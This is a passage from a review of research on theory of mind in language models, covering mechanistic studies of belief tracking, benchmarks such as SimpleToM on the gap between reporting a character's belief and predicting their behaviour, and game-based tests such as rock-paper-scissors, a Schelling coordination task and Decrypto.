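The experimenters then tested whether this signal directs the later heads' attention. In false-belief stories, those heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the truck's old location and 3.5% to its current one, with the rest going to other parts of the prompt, so the current location remained available. When the experimenters added a strong false-belief signal to true-belief stories, the heads attended more to the old location than to the current one, and accuracy fell from 93% to 64%. Removing the signal from false-belief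 stories also redirected attention, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%.

Redirected attention explains only part of this. Restoring the later heads' original queries reversed 58% of the shift in preference on true-belief stories and 21% on false-belief ones, compared with 5% to 7% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The signal must also affect the answer in other ways. Each story has only two locations, which makes it hard to distinguish a pointer to a particular location from a general bias towards the older one.

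### How a model looks up what a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the fetching step in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

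The model finds the answer through a mechanism called a lookback. It gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks whether it came first or second in the story. One copy of the drink's ID, the address, is stored at the word "coffee", next to the information the model may need later (the payload). When the question arrives, another copy, the pointer, forms at the end of the prompt. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the end of the prompt. The model does this twice. First, the binding lookback uses the IDs of Carla and the cup to find that the answer is the second drink. The answer lookback then turns "the second drink" into "coffee".

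One patching experiment shows the difference between the two steps. In the original story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. Another story used different drinks, and its answer was tea, the first drink. Prakash and colleagues patched the activations at the prompt's last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". So the patch had carried over "the first drink", and the model then looked up the first drink in the coffee story. From layer 56 onwards, the patch produced "tea", because the model had already fetched that word in the tea story.

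The model uses a further lookback when the story says whether one character can see what the other does. It forms a marker at that sentence in layers 10 to 23 and later uses the marker to retrieve information about the character being watched. This step is the closest to working out what Ana missed, but it is also the least understood, because stories with only two characters aren't enough to determine exactly what the model retrieves.

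Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms work together, with the mismatch signal selecting the old or the current value and a lookback retrieving it. This is plausible but untested, though someone could test it in a single model because Prakash and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their experiments used 80 stories at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they explain how the model succeeds but provide little evidence about why it fails.

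### What probes can and cannot show

Earlier work relied mostly on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property of a story from a model's activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) applied them to Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The probes had to predict whether a statement about the milk was true, and whether Noor would think it was true. Many attention heads contained enough information to answer the first question. On the second, most probes did no better than chance, but those trained on a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reported similar results for models that process video.

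A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also steered the model. Steering it along the direction for "Noor thinks this is true" made almost no difference. Steering along the direction for "Noor thinks this is true, but it is false" raised accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66% but lowered it on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%.

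*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows even more clearly that information can be present in a model's activations without being used. Its prompts were sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." From the activations at a colour word, a probe could tell perfectly whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality, but the part of those activations that controlled the answer held only the colour. Components at the end of the question selected between Anna's colour and the real one. When Steele and colleagues removed the component for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on Anna's colour fell from 96% to zero. A researcher relying only on the probe would have looked for the distinction in the wrong place. When a question mentioned neither Anna nor reality, the models usually gave the real colour,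 a default that resembles the curse of knowledge.

Patching and steering test what the model uses, but both have limits. A large enough change to the model's activations can alter its answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use, which is why Steele and colleagues also removed components from otherwise normal runs. Patching also detects only what is present at the patched tokens. Sahin and colleagues patched attention heads only at the last token of the prompt. The model may already have worked out at earlier tokens that Alice couldn't see Bob move the truck, and that inference is where one would most expect to find processing specific to minds.

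### Evidence for and against specialised parts

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han found that a component controlling answers about one kind of unreal or past situation also controlled answers about others, including beliefs, hypotheticals and yesterday's events. The pattern was weaker for paintings. This supports the view that models use a general mechanism rather than one specific to beliefs, but the text stated the beliefs outright. The models also had only about three billion parameters, and in their other paper, models of that size couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character had seen.

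The strongest evidence for specialisation comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. Each prompt described someone with a mistaken belief, such as that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and then asked either for the fact or for what the person believes. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy on the belief questions from 86% to 34% and barely affected accuracy on the fact questions. Switching off a few later heads did the opposite. These results show that the model uses separate parts to report beliefs and facts, but not that the layer 4 head is specific to beliefs, since it might be just as necessary for reporting what an old photograph shows.

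Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, searched 11 language models for the units (single numbers in a layer's output) that responded most strongly to ten false-belief stories compared with ten false-photograph stories. Switching off the top 1% did not lower theory-of-mind scores significantly more than switching off random units. Switching off units selected with arithmetic problems lowered those scores more. These results may reflect a flaw in the selection method rather than a lack of specialised units. The strength of a unit's response was a poor guide to its importance, since switching off the least responsive units sometimes did more damage than switching off the most responsive ones.

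Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of stories in *On Emergent Social World Models* and did find units that mattered for theory of mind. They also found suggestive evidence that models use some of the same mechanisms for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Some mechanisms could therefore support social reasoning without being specific to beliefs.

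### Whether a mismatch detector counts as theory of mind

Deborah Zaitchik introduced the photograph comparison in 1990 to test whether preschoolers struggle with beliefs in particular or with any representation that no longer matches the world. Brain researchers later adopted it. According to Sahin and colleagues' summary of the findings, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. Researchers usually interpret this as evidence that people have some machinery dedicated to thinking about minds. In 2011, Alicia Callejas and colleagues questioned whether the comparison measures theory of mind or working memory.

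This region also differs from the heads in Qwen in that its activity reflects what the other person believes, whether or not it is true. The mid-layer heads do nearly the reverse. On Python prompts, their outputs correlated strongly with whether the list was a copy (0.85) and hardly at all with the answer itself (0.06). So even if Qwen had a counterpart to the human region, these heads would not be it.

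One interpretation is that a general mismatch detector is not theory of mind. A Python list has no beliefs, and a model that handles Alice in the same way as the list may only be detecting that some records are out of date. It would then do well as long as people's beliefs stay fixed, like photographs, when the facts change. But people also guess, forget and draw conclusions. Ana might leave the call before the deadline changes and still suspect the new date, because she knows when the test lab closes.

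The other reading is that a mind may be built from general parts. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) compares a theory of mind to a small programming language with special words such as "knows" and "wants". Programmers often build such languages inside a general-purpose one like Python. The basic operations then contain nothing about minds, even though the whole program works out what people know. The comparison is about human thought, and nobody has shown that Qwen has an equivalent of the special words. But it explains why finding general parts can't settle which reading is right.

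The second reading seems right that theory of mind is an ability and doesn't require dedicated machinery. But the first is right that passing the classic test is weak evidence that a model understands anything particular to minds, if the model can pass by using a signal that also works for photographs and lists.

Stories with several people would be more informative. A single "out of date" signal is enough for Alice, but with Ana, Ben and Carla the model has to attach the right signal to the right person. Sahin and colleagues have not tested this, stories in which a character learns something new more than once, or the altered stories on which models often fail. Their models also had to answer immediately with just a place, a colour or a list item. Newer models that reason in writing first may work out much of what a character believes in the text they write, and experiments on a single token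 would not detect this.

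## Predicting what a person will do from what they believe

Suppose a language model has correctly inferred that Ana thinks the work is due on Friday. To predict that she will tell the client Friday, it has to combine that belief with what Ana wants, which is presumably to give the client the right date, and with the principle that people act on what they believe, even when it is false. This reasoning is simple, but the question "What will Ana tell the client?" doesn't mention her beliefs, so the model also has to notice that they matter. If it doesn't, it may predict that she will say Wednesday, which is both the real deadline and the last date mentioned in the transcript, even if it can correctly report that she thinks the deadline is Friday.

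### Three questions about the same story

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test for this step. In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

| Type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Is Mary likely to be aware of the mouldy chips? | No |
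| Behaviour | Will Mary pay for the chips or report the mould? | Pay for them |
| Judgment | Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? | Yes |

All three answers depend on Mary being unable to see into the can, which the reader has to infer. Gu and colleagues avoided words such as "sees", "notices" and "believes", because a model could otherwise find the answer by matching keywords. They had language models write 3,600 stories set in shops, hospitals, schools and offices, and kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators accepted. Every question has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

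Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, of which these six were among the strongest (accuracy in %):

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (2024) | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

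GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored the same as Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, on the behaviour questions. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were much more consistent across the three question types.

A judgment score of 15% is too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o must tend strongly to call Mary's purchase unreasonable, as it would be for someone who knew about the mould. This looks like the curse of knowledge, but in adults that bias only shifts estimates, while here it reverses most of the answers.

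One of GPT-4o's answers shows how this happens. Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the toolbox contains a dangerous snake, so the neighbour's main concern would be safety, and predicted that the neighbour would alert animal control. Its answer did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

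Models predicted behaviour much better in stories where someone sells a health product and conceals its flaws. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training has made models more alert to medical topics. But the models did not get better at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. For example, they predicted that an athlete would buy a cream containing a banned substance, and then called the purchase unreasonable.

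There is little evidence on newer models. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) ran part of SimpleToM on language models that had to reply with just an option label. GPT-5.6 Luna got 49.7% of all questions right, and a July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 67.0%. These figures can't be compared directly with the table above, since GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% in this test but averaged only 24.4% in the original one. They also don't show which type of question caused the errors.

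### The explicit-to-applied gap

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, express the difference as a single number. They divide a test into explicit and applied questions, and define the explicit-to-applied gap as the difference between the two accuracies:

Δ = accuracy(explicit) − accuracy(applied)

In one run of SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions and 28.9% of the behaviour questions correctly. The gap is 70.5 percentage points, or 71.9 if judgment questions are included with the behaviour questions. The model was nearly perfect on the mental-state questions and far below chance on the other two kinds, so its overall score of 51.5% misleadingly resembles guessing. A small gap is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that fails both mental-state and applied questions also has a small gap.

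The gap depends heavily on how researchers obtain the answer. Gu and colleagues had each model write the letter of the option it chose. Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each option and took the more probable one as its answer. With the first method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.1% on mental states and 38.5% on behaviour, a gap of 49.6 points. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.4% on judgments with the first method and 74.0% with the second. The models and stories are essentially the same, so the prompt or the scoring must account for most of the change.

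Another problem is that nobody in SimpleToM's stories knows the hidden fact, so the right answer to the mental-state question is always "no", and a model that habitually says "no" would get full marks on it. This may have happened with the smallest models. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on mental states, well above the larger Llama-3.2-3B at 62.1%, but only 22.1% on behaviour. Gu and colleagues deliberately left out true-belief stories because a model can answer those from the facts alone, but such stories are also the usual way to detect this habit. The gap between mental-state and behaviour scores in large models is probably real, since they do well on mental states in many other tests, but SimpleToM alone can't show its exact size.

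Saxena and colleagues found much smaller gaps on two other tests. On OpenToM, the three models they studied had gaps between −0.8 and 8.5 points. On DynToM, Qwen scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. But neither test pairs explicit and applied questions about the same fact, so the results are weak evidence that the gap is specific to SimpleToM. In OpenToM, for example, the explicit questions concern characters' attitudes, while the applied ones concern consequences, such as whether a basket is now less full.

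### Reminders, worked examples and test-time training

Saxena and colleagues then tried to close the gap in three models with downloadable weights. In the simplest method, a reminder, they asked the model the mental-state question first, then put that question and the model's answer above the behaviour or judgment question. Unlike SimToM, a reminder leaves the mould in the story and adds the model's own statement that Mary is unaware of it.

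They also gave the models a worked example, which was a behaviour question from the same family of scenarios together with its right answer.

Their own method, belief-state test-time training, uses that answered question to adjust the model instead of showing it in the prompt. The experimenters attach a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the top quarter of the model's layers. They train the adapter on the answered question for three steps, have the model answer the new question, and reset the adapter before the next one. The training raises the probability of the right option relative to the others. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to option *i*, the training minimises

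loss = −log(*p*[correct] / Σ *p*ᵢ)

For example, if the model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.06, the right option's share is a quarter and the loss is 1.39. The loss approaches zero as that share approaches one.

The table shows accuracy in % on behaviour questions, followed by accuracy on judgments:

| Help given | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
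| None | 28.9 / 26.2 | 50.7 / 74.0 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Reminder | 63.2 / 34.0 | 62.0 / 85.4 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Test-time training | 37.1 / 26.4 | 55.0 / 74.5 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
| Reminder and training | 69.7 / 33.7 | 66.4 / 86.4 | 77.3 / 18.7 |
| Worked example | 66.0 / 14.0 | 60.5 / 45.4 | 73.4 / 26.8 |

The reminder raised Llama's behaviour prediction score by 34.3 points, and training added another 6.5. The benefit of training depended on seeing the right answer. When Saxena and colleagues trained the adapter on the story text alone, Llama's overall score rose only from 51.5% to 51.7%, compared with 54.2% after training on the question with its answer.

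The worked example improved behaviour prediction in all three models, but it made judgments much worse in Llama and Qwen. If Llama had learned from the example that people can't act on facts hidden from them, its judgments should have improved too. It may instead have learned something narrower, such as choosing the option that ignores the hidden fact. The example helped GPT-oss with judgments, and an example from a different family of scenarios helped it more, raising its score to 42.2%, which is still worse than guessing.

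The models still had difficulty tracking beliefs over time. Each DynToM item has five scenes in which the characters' beliefs, feelings and plans change. In one item, a hotel's business analyst, Henry, becomes suspicious of some guests, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later suspects the staff of theft instead. The model chooses from seven or eight options to say what Henry believes in a given scene or how his belief changes across all five. Without help, Llama scored 19.7%, Qwen 35.7% and GPT-oss 13.0%, where guessing would score about 14%. Worked examples raised Llama to 32.6% and Qwen to 39.9% but helped GPT-oss little.

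As a further control, the experimenters gave the models a table of the correct mental states in each scene. Even then, the scores reached only 22.0% for Llama, 42.2% for Qwen and 14.5% for GPT-oss. Mistakes about what Henry believed in each scene therefore can't be the main reason for the low scores. The models may have been unable to use the table, or the scoring method may not suit them. GPT-oss normally reasons before it answers, but the scoring method skips that step by calculating the probability of each option directly.

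### Missing capacity or unused competence

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to an action, or they may have the relevant social knowledge but not reliably use it unless prompted to.

The strongest evidence that models can predict behaviour but don't always use that ability comes from larger models. When Gu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a reminder, its behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgment score from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, though it still got most judgments wrong. When they added an instruction to reason carefully about what each person is aware of, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B all averaged between 94% and 97% across the three question types.

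General advice was much less effective. Telling GPT-4o to consider everyone's mental state lowered its behaviour score slightly, to 47.3%, and telling it to think step by step raised the score only to 62.8%. Personas didn't close the gap either. With five personas, including a lawyer and a psychologist but no character from the stories, its behaviour score stayed between 47.6% and 55.8%, and its judgment score never passed 17.2%.

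But a reminder may work even if the model doesn't reason from its own answer. Chung and colleagues tested this with Jev, a decision model that chooses between given options and doesn't write text. On 200 behaviour questions from SimpleToM, Jev scored 65.0% without help. Adding the mental-state question without an answer raised its score to 80.5%. Adding the question with Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%, but so did answering "no" every time. Jev still scored 75.5% when given the opposite of its own answer.

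That last result is hard to reconcile with reasoning from belief to action. A model that used the information that Mary is aware of the mould should predict that she will report it, so its accuracy should fall below 65%. Most of Jev's improvement must have come from the question drawing attention to awareness. This is still compatible with unused competence, since the model may only need to know what is relevant. But Jev is an unusual kind of model, and the four other decision models in this experiment mostly gained little or did worse with the same additions. Nobody has run this control on Llama or GPT-4o.

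Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, propose a more specific version of unused competence, in which models can make each inference separately but fail to connect them. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models to write an if–then rule before answering. In the story of Noor and the swapped milk, the rule might be "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte." The training rewarded correct answers and the correct format. Across four tests, the Qwen models averaged 74.2%, compared with 67.0% after the same kind of training with free-form reasoning.

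The results on individual tests give less support to Oh and colleagues' explanation. BigToM is the only one of the four tests that covers the link between belief and action, and the rules raised the largest model's score on it by just 1.1 points, from 92.9% to 94.0%. The same model gained over ten points on each of two tests about where characters think objects are. The rewards also never depended on whether a rule was true. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may have come from short, structured reasoning of any kind.

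The argument that models lack the capacity rests on failures that remained after help, such as the low scores on DynToM. These failures don't prove that the capacity is missing, because a different kind of help might have worked. On Hi-ToM, a test of higher-order beliefs, Qwen scored 40.7% after test-time training but 60.6% with worked examples. Success with worked examples is also ambiguous, because the examples might bring out an ability the model already had or supply part of the solution.

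True-belief versions of the SimpleToM stories would help test whether a model reasons from a character's beliefs. If Mary opened the can and looked inside, a model that does so would change its prediction, whereas one that had learned to ignore hidden facts would still predict that she pays. Saxena and colleagues' models are also fairly small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so their findings are weak evidence about why GPT-5 got a third of its behaviour predictions wrong.

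### Whether GPT-4o has one causal model of minds

A model could answer all three questions about Mary correctly by learning which behaviour usually goes with which kind of story. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls this associative theory of mind and contrasts it with causal theory of mind, which is understanding mental states as causes of behaviour. Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for causal theory of mind. They reasoned that a causal model should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should also be abstract enough to work the same way in different settings, and consistent, so that its predictions from minds to actions agree with its inferences from actions to minds.

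ContainerWorld and MovieWorld are two tasks with the same logical structure. In ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. In MovieWorld, a character with similar beliefs and preferences is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each film is action, romance or a mixture. Waiting for the later film corresponds to walking to the basket.

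In both tasks, the sensible choice is the nearer or earlier option unless the character believes it offers only what they dislike. Muchovej and colleagues ran all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires and recorded the probability GPT-4o assigned to each action. They compared its predictions with a rule-based model of human reasoning and with versions of that model that left out beliefs, desires or costs. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full model best in both tasks, so it passed the test of coherence. The test was fairly easy, because Jason should open the nearby box in 85% of cases. Still, GPT-4o matched the full model better than a rule that always chose the box did.

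It did much worse on abstractness. If GPT-4o applied one model of minds to both tasks, its answers about fruit should closely predict its answers about films. The actual correlations were:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| Action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
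| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

Only the belief inferences carried over well. Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, since walking 50 steps is a different kind of burden from waiting an extra 85 minutes. But that difference seems a poor explanation for the correlation of 0.18 on desires, because choosing the later film and choosing the distant basket should reveal the same preferences. Muchovej and colleagues do not report the same correlations for people, so it is unclear how far below human performance these are.

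For consistency, they compared GPT-4o with itself within each task. They used its action predictions to calculate which mental states it ought to infer from an action, according to Bayes' rule:

*P*(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ *P*(*a*, *n* | *m*) · *P*(*m*)

Here *m* is the mental state in question, *a* is the action, and *n* is the other mental states already known. They then checked whether GPT-4o's direct answers matched this calculation.

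Because a model might have a causal theory without following Bayes' rule, the experimenters added a more lenient check. Suppose Jason walks to the basket although he believes the box contains only apples, and GPT-4o infers that he likes apples. The experimenters then put that desire into the prediction task. If GPT-4o predicts that Jason will open the box, its inference doesn't explain what he did. Even an odd theory of Jason could pass this check if the desires it inferred from his actions also predicted those actions. GPT-4o fell short on both measures in both tasks.

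These results apply to one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Muchovej and colleagues tested in November 2024. They expected other models to behave similarly. Newer models have since replaced that version, and a different kind of test gives some reason to expect them to do better. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, used tasks in which models had to act on what they and others knew. Models released before mid-2025 failed all of the tasks, while more recent ones reached human level at modelling what others know. It is still unknown whether those newer models would also give matching answers about Jason's fruit and the festival's films.

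## Acting on another agent's knowledge in games and shared tasks

Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's actions to what others know. Researchers test it with games and shared tasks that score a model on what it does. A low score is harder to interpret than a wrong answer on the Sally-Anne false-belief test, because the model may have misjudged its partner, or judged correctly and then misapplied the rules, lost track of a long history or planned badly.

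### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they test only prediction. Psychologists can test people this way because someone who knows what another person will do normally uses that knowledge in deciding how to act. Riemer and colleagues think researchers cannot assume that a language model does the same.

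Their main experiment used rock-paper-scissors. A model played 100 rounds against an opponent that made the same move every time, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. They recorded how often the model predicted the next move correctly. To measure functional theory of mind, they used regret, which is the payoff of the best possible play minus the payoff the model actually got. With *r*\*ₜ for the best payoff in round *t* and *r*ₜ for the actual one, the regret per round over *T* rounds is

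regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ) / *T*

Always playing paper against rock gives a regret of 0, while choosing at random gives about 1. Another calculation gives the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
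| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 70B predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but played about as well as if it had chosen its own at random. Models like it chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This is sensible against an opponent who might exploit a pattern, but it misses easy wins against one who never changes.

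Including the model's own prediction in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Mixtral's regret was 0.643 with this prompt, even though its predictions were right 92% of the time. The experimenters then told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, what the opponent was about to play. Its regret was 0.238, slightly worse than the 0.213 it achieved by reasoning step by step without that information. Adding an instruction to maximise its payoff lowered its regret to 0.153, and removing the table of payoffs from the prompt lowered it further, to 0.103.

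When a model knows its opponent's next move, it has nothing left to work out about the opponent, so the remaining errors must have another cause. Riemer and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of reasoning over a long history of play. Their experiment is good evidence that a model can predict a move correctly and still respond poorly, but I don't think the whole gap between prediction and action is a failure to understand others.

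The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed the opposite pattern, with a regret of only 0.074 although it predicted just 63.7% of the moves. Against an opponent that reacted to its play, its regret rose to 0.906. The simple learning program in the table did well without representing minds, by learning which moves had worked well. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by how well an agent adapts, not how. That definition suits someone choosing an assistant, but it means that low regret can't show that a model considered what its partner knows.

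One objection is that "broken" is too strong, since a system that only gives advice may need nothing beyond good predictions. Riemer and colleagues reply that people decide how much freedom to give a system partly by how reliably it acts, and that prediction scores can mislead them about this. The reply is fair, but prediction tests still measure prediction well. The models are also old, and GPT-5 has since beaten the human average at rock-paper-scissors against more sophisticated opponents in the experiment by Sohail and colleagues.

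### Choosing the same word without talking

In rock-paper-scissors, the only thing hidden from a player is the opponent's next move. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which the best action depends on what each player knows about the other. They call it the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, after the Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out to all of them. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both go to the big clock.

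In one round, two copies of a model play together, one prompted to be a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" in random order, and they win only if they choose the same word. The experimenters vary who knows whose profession, and each player always knows how much the other has been told.

| Who knows what | Rational word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
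| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It fits both jobs, and nothing favours "fabric" over "scalpel" or the reverse |
| The tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know who the partner is | Scalpel | The surgeon's job is the only one that both players know about |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | Neither player can expect the other to favour a word from an unknown job |

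The middle case requires the most reasoning. The surgeon doesn't know that its partner sews, so it can't identify "stitches" as the shared word. But it knows that its partner knows it is a surgeon, which makes "scalpel" the natural choice. The tailor has to reconstruct this reasoning and give up both "fabric" and "stitches", even though "stitches" looks like the ideal compromise to anyone who knows both professions. This case tests only the tailor, because a surgeon that considered only its own job would also say "scalpel".

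Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games across 14 models, with 90 games per model covering ten pairs of professions, three states of knowledge and three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the rational word almost every time, whether both players knew each other's profession or only one did. When only one did, most of the other models succeeded in just 20% to 30% of games. They usually failed because the better-informed player chose its own word or the shared one.

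When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly all the models failed when prompted only for a word, or for step-by-step reasoning and a word. Most scored between 10% and 30% with a third prompt, which included an instruction to consider what each player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble in this condition without that instruction.

Rocca and colleagues had the written reasoning from failed games sorted by type of error, to separate mistakes about the partner from other mistakes. In the one-sided condition, the most common errors concerned what the partner knew. One model playing a tailor wrote that its partner, a surgeon, knew it was a tailor, which the prompt had explicitly ruled out. When neither player knew the other's profession, the most common error was to treat a word from the model's own profession as the obvious choice for everyone. Both errors resemble the curse of knowledge.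 When each player knew the other's profession, the errors had more to do with the game itself, such as far-fetched word associations or an invented rule that the choice should be original. In many failed games, the model described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word.

The sorting is less reliable than the scores because Gemini 3.1 Pro did it, without a formal check against human judgments. It also wrote the scenarios, which could have helped it in the game, since the right answers depend on which words it associates with which jobs. It was the only top model tested, and most of the others had between 1 and 31 billion parameters, so the gap may largely reflect size.

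"Bicycle" may also not be the only reasonable choice. A surgeon that notices "fabric" on the list could guess that its partner works with cloth and choose "stitches", which would be clever rather than self-centred. This doesn't explain most of the failures, which usually involved a player choosing its own word. A more basic problem is that each model played only ten games per condition and prompt, so a score of 20% means two wins. Two of the ten pairs are also a tailor and a surgeon with almost identical words. No people have played the game yet, so nobody knows how often two strangers would agree on "bicycle".

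### Giving hints that an eavesdropper can't use

Two copies of one model also share their word associations, which could help them agree without reasoning about each other. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025), which turns the board game Decrypto into a test for language models, shows how much these shared associations can matter.

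Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, for example star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives one hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve both hear the hints and try to work out the code, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. Everyone then sees the code, so Eve gradually learns what kind of hint goes with each number. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they last eight turns.

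Alice therefore has to consider what Bob knows and what Eve could have learned. Bob also has to consider what Alice expects of Eve. Lupu and colleagues show this by assuming that Alice chooses hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't. If all codes are equally likely beforehand, Bob should then judge each one by

*P*(code) ∝ *L*ᵃ · (1 − *E*)ᵇ

Here *L* is how well the hints fit the code based on their meaning alone, and *E* is Alice's estimate of the chance that Eve would guess the code. The exponent *a* grows with the penalty for a misunderstanding, and *b* grows with the penalty for an interception.

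Suppose the hint "fusion" could mean star or jazz, and an earlier hint for jazz was "saxophone". Eve could easily connect the two hints, so Alice would probably have avoided "fusion" as a hint for jazz. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the two codes fit equally well, and Eve's chances are 60% for the jazz code and 10% for the star code, Bob should assign the star code a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. If there have been no interceptions before the last turn, one would do no harm, so *b* is zero and Bob can ignore Eve.

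Lupu and colleagues chose this game because it doesn't require arithmetic, spatial reasoning or keeping track of where objects have moved. They also tested 625 variations of the prompts on two Llama models, which made little difference to how long the games lasted. A badly worded prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the poor play. However, the models could still lose because they give or interpret hints badly, even if they correctly judge what each player knows.

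Two simple programs that matched words by statistical similarity, without reasoning about a partner, outplayed all the language models when they played together. Their success came from similar word associations, and it disappeared when those associations differed. For one program, "oil" is the 50th closest word to "fire", while for the other it isn't even in the top thousand. When the experimenters replayed ten human games with a program in Bob's place, the programs lost all ten, including the four that the original human teams had won. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking came closest to the human teams, with an average win rate of 16.7%, compared with 3.3% for GPT-4o. Wins between two copies of a model, as in Rocca and colleagues' game, may therefore be weak evidence of how that model would do with a person.

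The clearest evidence of how the models reason about other minds comes from a question the experimenters added to the game, which asked Alice to predict Eve's guess after giving her hints. Eve guessed the right code about 52% of the time, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted on nearly every turn that she would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both newer reasoning models, were among those that made this mistake. The models made it even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and has to guess among 24 possible codes. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords didn't correct it.

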